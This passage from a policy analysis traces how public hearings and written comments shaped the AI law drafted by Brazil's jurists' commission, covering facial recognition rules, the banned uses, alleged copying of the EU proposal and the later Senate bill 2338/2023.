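According to the final report, most speakers on the subject wanted sector agencies to regulate AI, though some of them also wanted a body to coordinate those agencies. Mendes said the hearings and written comments had made clear that central governance was essential for legal certainty. She argued that someone had to receive the impact assessments, update the list of high-risk uses and check that companies met their duties. This is the best-documented case of the hearings influencing the draft law's institutional rules, although the speakers had been more divided than she suggested.

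The draft leaves open whether the authority should be a new agency, as Hartmann wanted, or the data protection authority, as Laranjeira had suggested. This is probably because Brazil's constitution lets only the president propose bills that create federal executive bodies. About a dozen speakers had also asked for a council or similar body with members from several sectors. They included Rony Vainzof of the São Paulo commerce federation and Raquel Saraiva of the Recife research institute IP.rec, who disagreed with each other about sanctions. The draft has no such council, and the commission did not explain why in its statement.

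The data-mining exception lets research and journalism organisations, museums, archives and libraries copy works for analysis if this does not unreasonably harm the owners' economic interests or compete with normal use of the works. Others may do the same if they have lawful access and do not communicate the works to the public. The commission said it sought the balance that people had asked for in their communications. But Souza's speech may have made little difference, because Valente, who led the group on innovation, already favoured an exception.

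### Facial recognition from request to article

Rená and Laranjeira asked for a ban on facial recognition in policing, and Silvio Almeida said that some technologies should face a ban or a moratorium. No police force spoke at the hearings. The federal police answered in writing on 10 June, after Mendes reported the demand for a ban. The Polícia Federal's *Ofício nº 185/2022/DIREX/PF* (2022) calls a ban radical and a step backwards, and favours state control and auditing of the technology instead.

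In their comment, the police said facial recognition software should compare a face with a database and produce a list of candidates ranked by similarity, which a trained specialist should then review. They said police should never treat the software's result alone as definitive proof of a crime. They listed uses such as finding fugitives, missing people and murderers, and warned that criticism based on data a few years old might be wrong because accuracy was improving fast. The police were then installing a biometric system with a facial recognition module, so a ban could have affected their plans. They offered three specialists to speak to the commission, but it held no further public hearings.

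This is a reasonable defence of searching a database for a suspect's face, but a weaker one of cameras that scan everyone in a street. The police cited a count of 98 countries that used facial recognition and three that had banned it, but the count did not separate the two uses. The police also acknowledged in their comment that France and many other EU countries were not using the technology in real time.

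Article 15 of the draft deals with the street cameras. In public security work, it allows continuous remote biometric identification in places open to the public only if a specific federal law provides for it and a judge authorises it for an individual criminal case. Even then, police may use it only for crimes with a maximum sentence of more than two years, for crimes in progress, or to look for victims and missing people. The federal law must require an official to review the match before anyone acts against the person identified.

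Until Congress passed that law, the article would have worked as a moratorium, the milder of Almeida's two options. After that, it would have allowed use closer to the regulated use the police defended, but with a judge's permission. The police could still have searched a database for a single photograph, subject to the ordinary duties for high-risk systems. Laranjeira had also wanted to ban predictive policing and emotion recognition. The draft treats predictive policing as high risk and requires that people be told about emotion recognition systems.

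The commission credited article 15 to "multiple contributions" that had pointed to the danger. When Mendes introduced the forbidden uses, she also mentioned many written suggestions from civil society and researchers. Participants therefore probably deserve credit for getting a special rule included, and written comments may have mattered as much as speeches. The rule's wording came from elsewhere. The clause requiring "proportionate and strictly necessary" measures repeats, almost word for word, the LGPD's provision on a future law on data in public security. The exceptions resemble those in the European Commission's 2021 proposal, which also let police search for victims and for suspects in serious crimes. The police comment may have helped to prevent an outright ban, but Mendes did not mention it on 1 December, and it does not appear in the statement of reasons.

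### The three bans and the charge of copying Europe

Article 14 bans three uses of AI as excessive risks: subliminal techniques that lead people to endanger themselves, the exploitation of vulnerable groups to the same end, and general scoring of citizens by the state when it is illegitimate or disproportionate. Companies may still score people, although Laranjeira had wanted to ban that too.

The draft does not ban machines that decide who lives or dies, although Prestes had asked for a ban and Mendes had reported support for one. Article 11 requires a human to make the final decision wherever a system's output could endanger life or have effects that are hard to reverse. For software that allocates intensive-care beds, this meets much of Prestes's concern, but the draft does not mention autonomous weapons.

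The European Commission's proposal contains the same three bans, and Priscila Lauande Rodrigues had listed them on panel 6. In 2023 an article on the news site RedeGN described the jurists' text as a new bill strongly inspired by the much-criticised European one. Some of the draft's vocabulary supports this. Most of the draft uses *pessoa natural*, the Brazilian legal term for a human being as distinct from a company. But the high-risk entries on criminal investigation, and one of the criteria for extending the list, use *pessoa singular*, the term used in Portugal and in the Portuguese versions of EU texts. The drafters evidently worked from the Portuguese version of an EU text.

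In its statement of reasons, the commission denied having made a "legal transplant" and said that several experts at the June seminar had warned against one. It pointed to the definitions of discrimination it had adopted because of Brazil's structural inequality. "Transplant" is a fair description of the draft's risk categories but not of the whole draft, which also had a chapter of rights for people affected by AI, a liability regime and an exception for data mining. The European proposal had none of these.

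The jurists explained why they started afresh. Mendes praised the Chamber's bill as a pioneer in setting out principles and said the commission had tried to go further. The final report adds that most speakers wanted more concrete provisions. It quotes twelve who did and four who wanted a general law. Neither group includes Tauk, who had defended a law of principles at length, so the report undercounts the speakers who wanted a general law. The commission had some support for replacing the bill, but it did not explain article by article why it kept so little of the original.

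### From the draft to the Senate's bill

According to a later Senado Federal committee report, Pacheco's Bill 2338/2023 drew on the jurists' text "to a large extent". The committee began work after August 2023, and its rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, presented his own preliminary text on 24 April 2024. Two weeks later, the anti-facial-recognition campaign Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("take my face out of your sights") and five allied groups sent him a submission, which the Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) published.

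By the last months of the committee's work, its text listed remote biometric identification as an excessive risk. The jurists had put it in a separate article, so the new label, at least, was closer to what the campaigners wanted. Senator Mecias de Jesus proposed deleting the item, according to a Senado Federal report on the amendments. He also proposed removing AI systems used in the courts from the high-risk list if a human supervised them.

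The committee approved the bill on 5 December 2024, and the full Senate passed it on 10 December. The bill had received nearly 200 amendments, Brasil de Fato reported in *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024). The approved text still graded systems by risk, according to their effect on human life and fundamental rights, and set different duties for each level. The senators considered the bill under urgency, as the deputies had done with Bill 21/2020, but only after it had spent more than a year in committee.

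In the final negotiations, the government and opposition disagreed about passages requiring AI systems to respect the integrity of information and combat disinformation, a subject the jurists' draft had not covered. Brasil de Fato reported that Gomes removed some passages to get an agreement.

The bill then needed the approval of the Chamber, which set up a special committee in April 2025, according to O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025). Data Privacy Brasil (2025) observed the Chamber's hearings that year, sorted the speakers by sector and looked for "emerging themes" that had not been part of the Senate's discussion.

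The jurists knowingly postponed some of the subjects that later received more attention. Just after the vote in December 2022, commission member Juliano Maranhão said they had concentrated on providers, operators, users and the people AI affects. He said that effects on employment and the environment, and ways to channel investment into AI, would need further debate and possibly other laws. The draft does treat software that hires, dismisses or monitors workers as high risk, but it has no rule on jobs lost to automation. On the environment, it goes little further than a general principle and a duty to report serious damage. Both subjects returned in the Presidência da República's *Exposição de Motivos* (2025), which provides for guidelines to reduce AI's harm to workers and certification programmes to lower its environmental impact.
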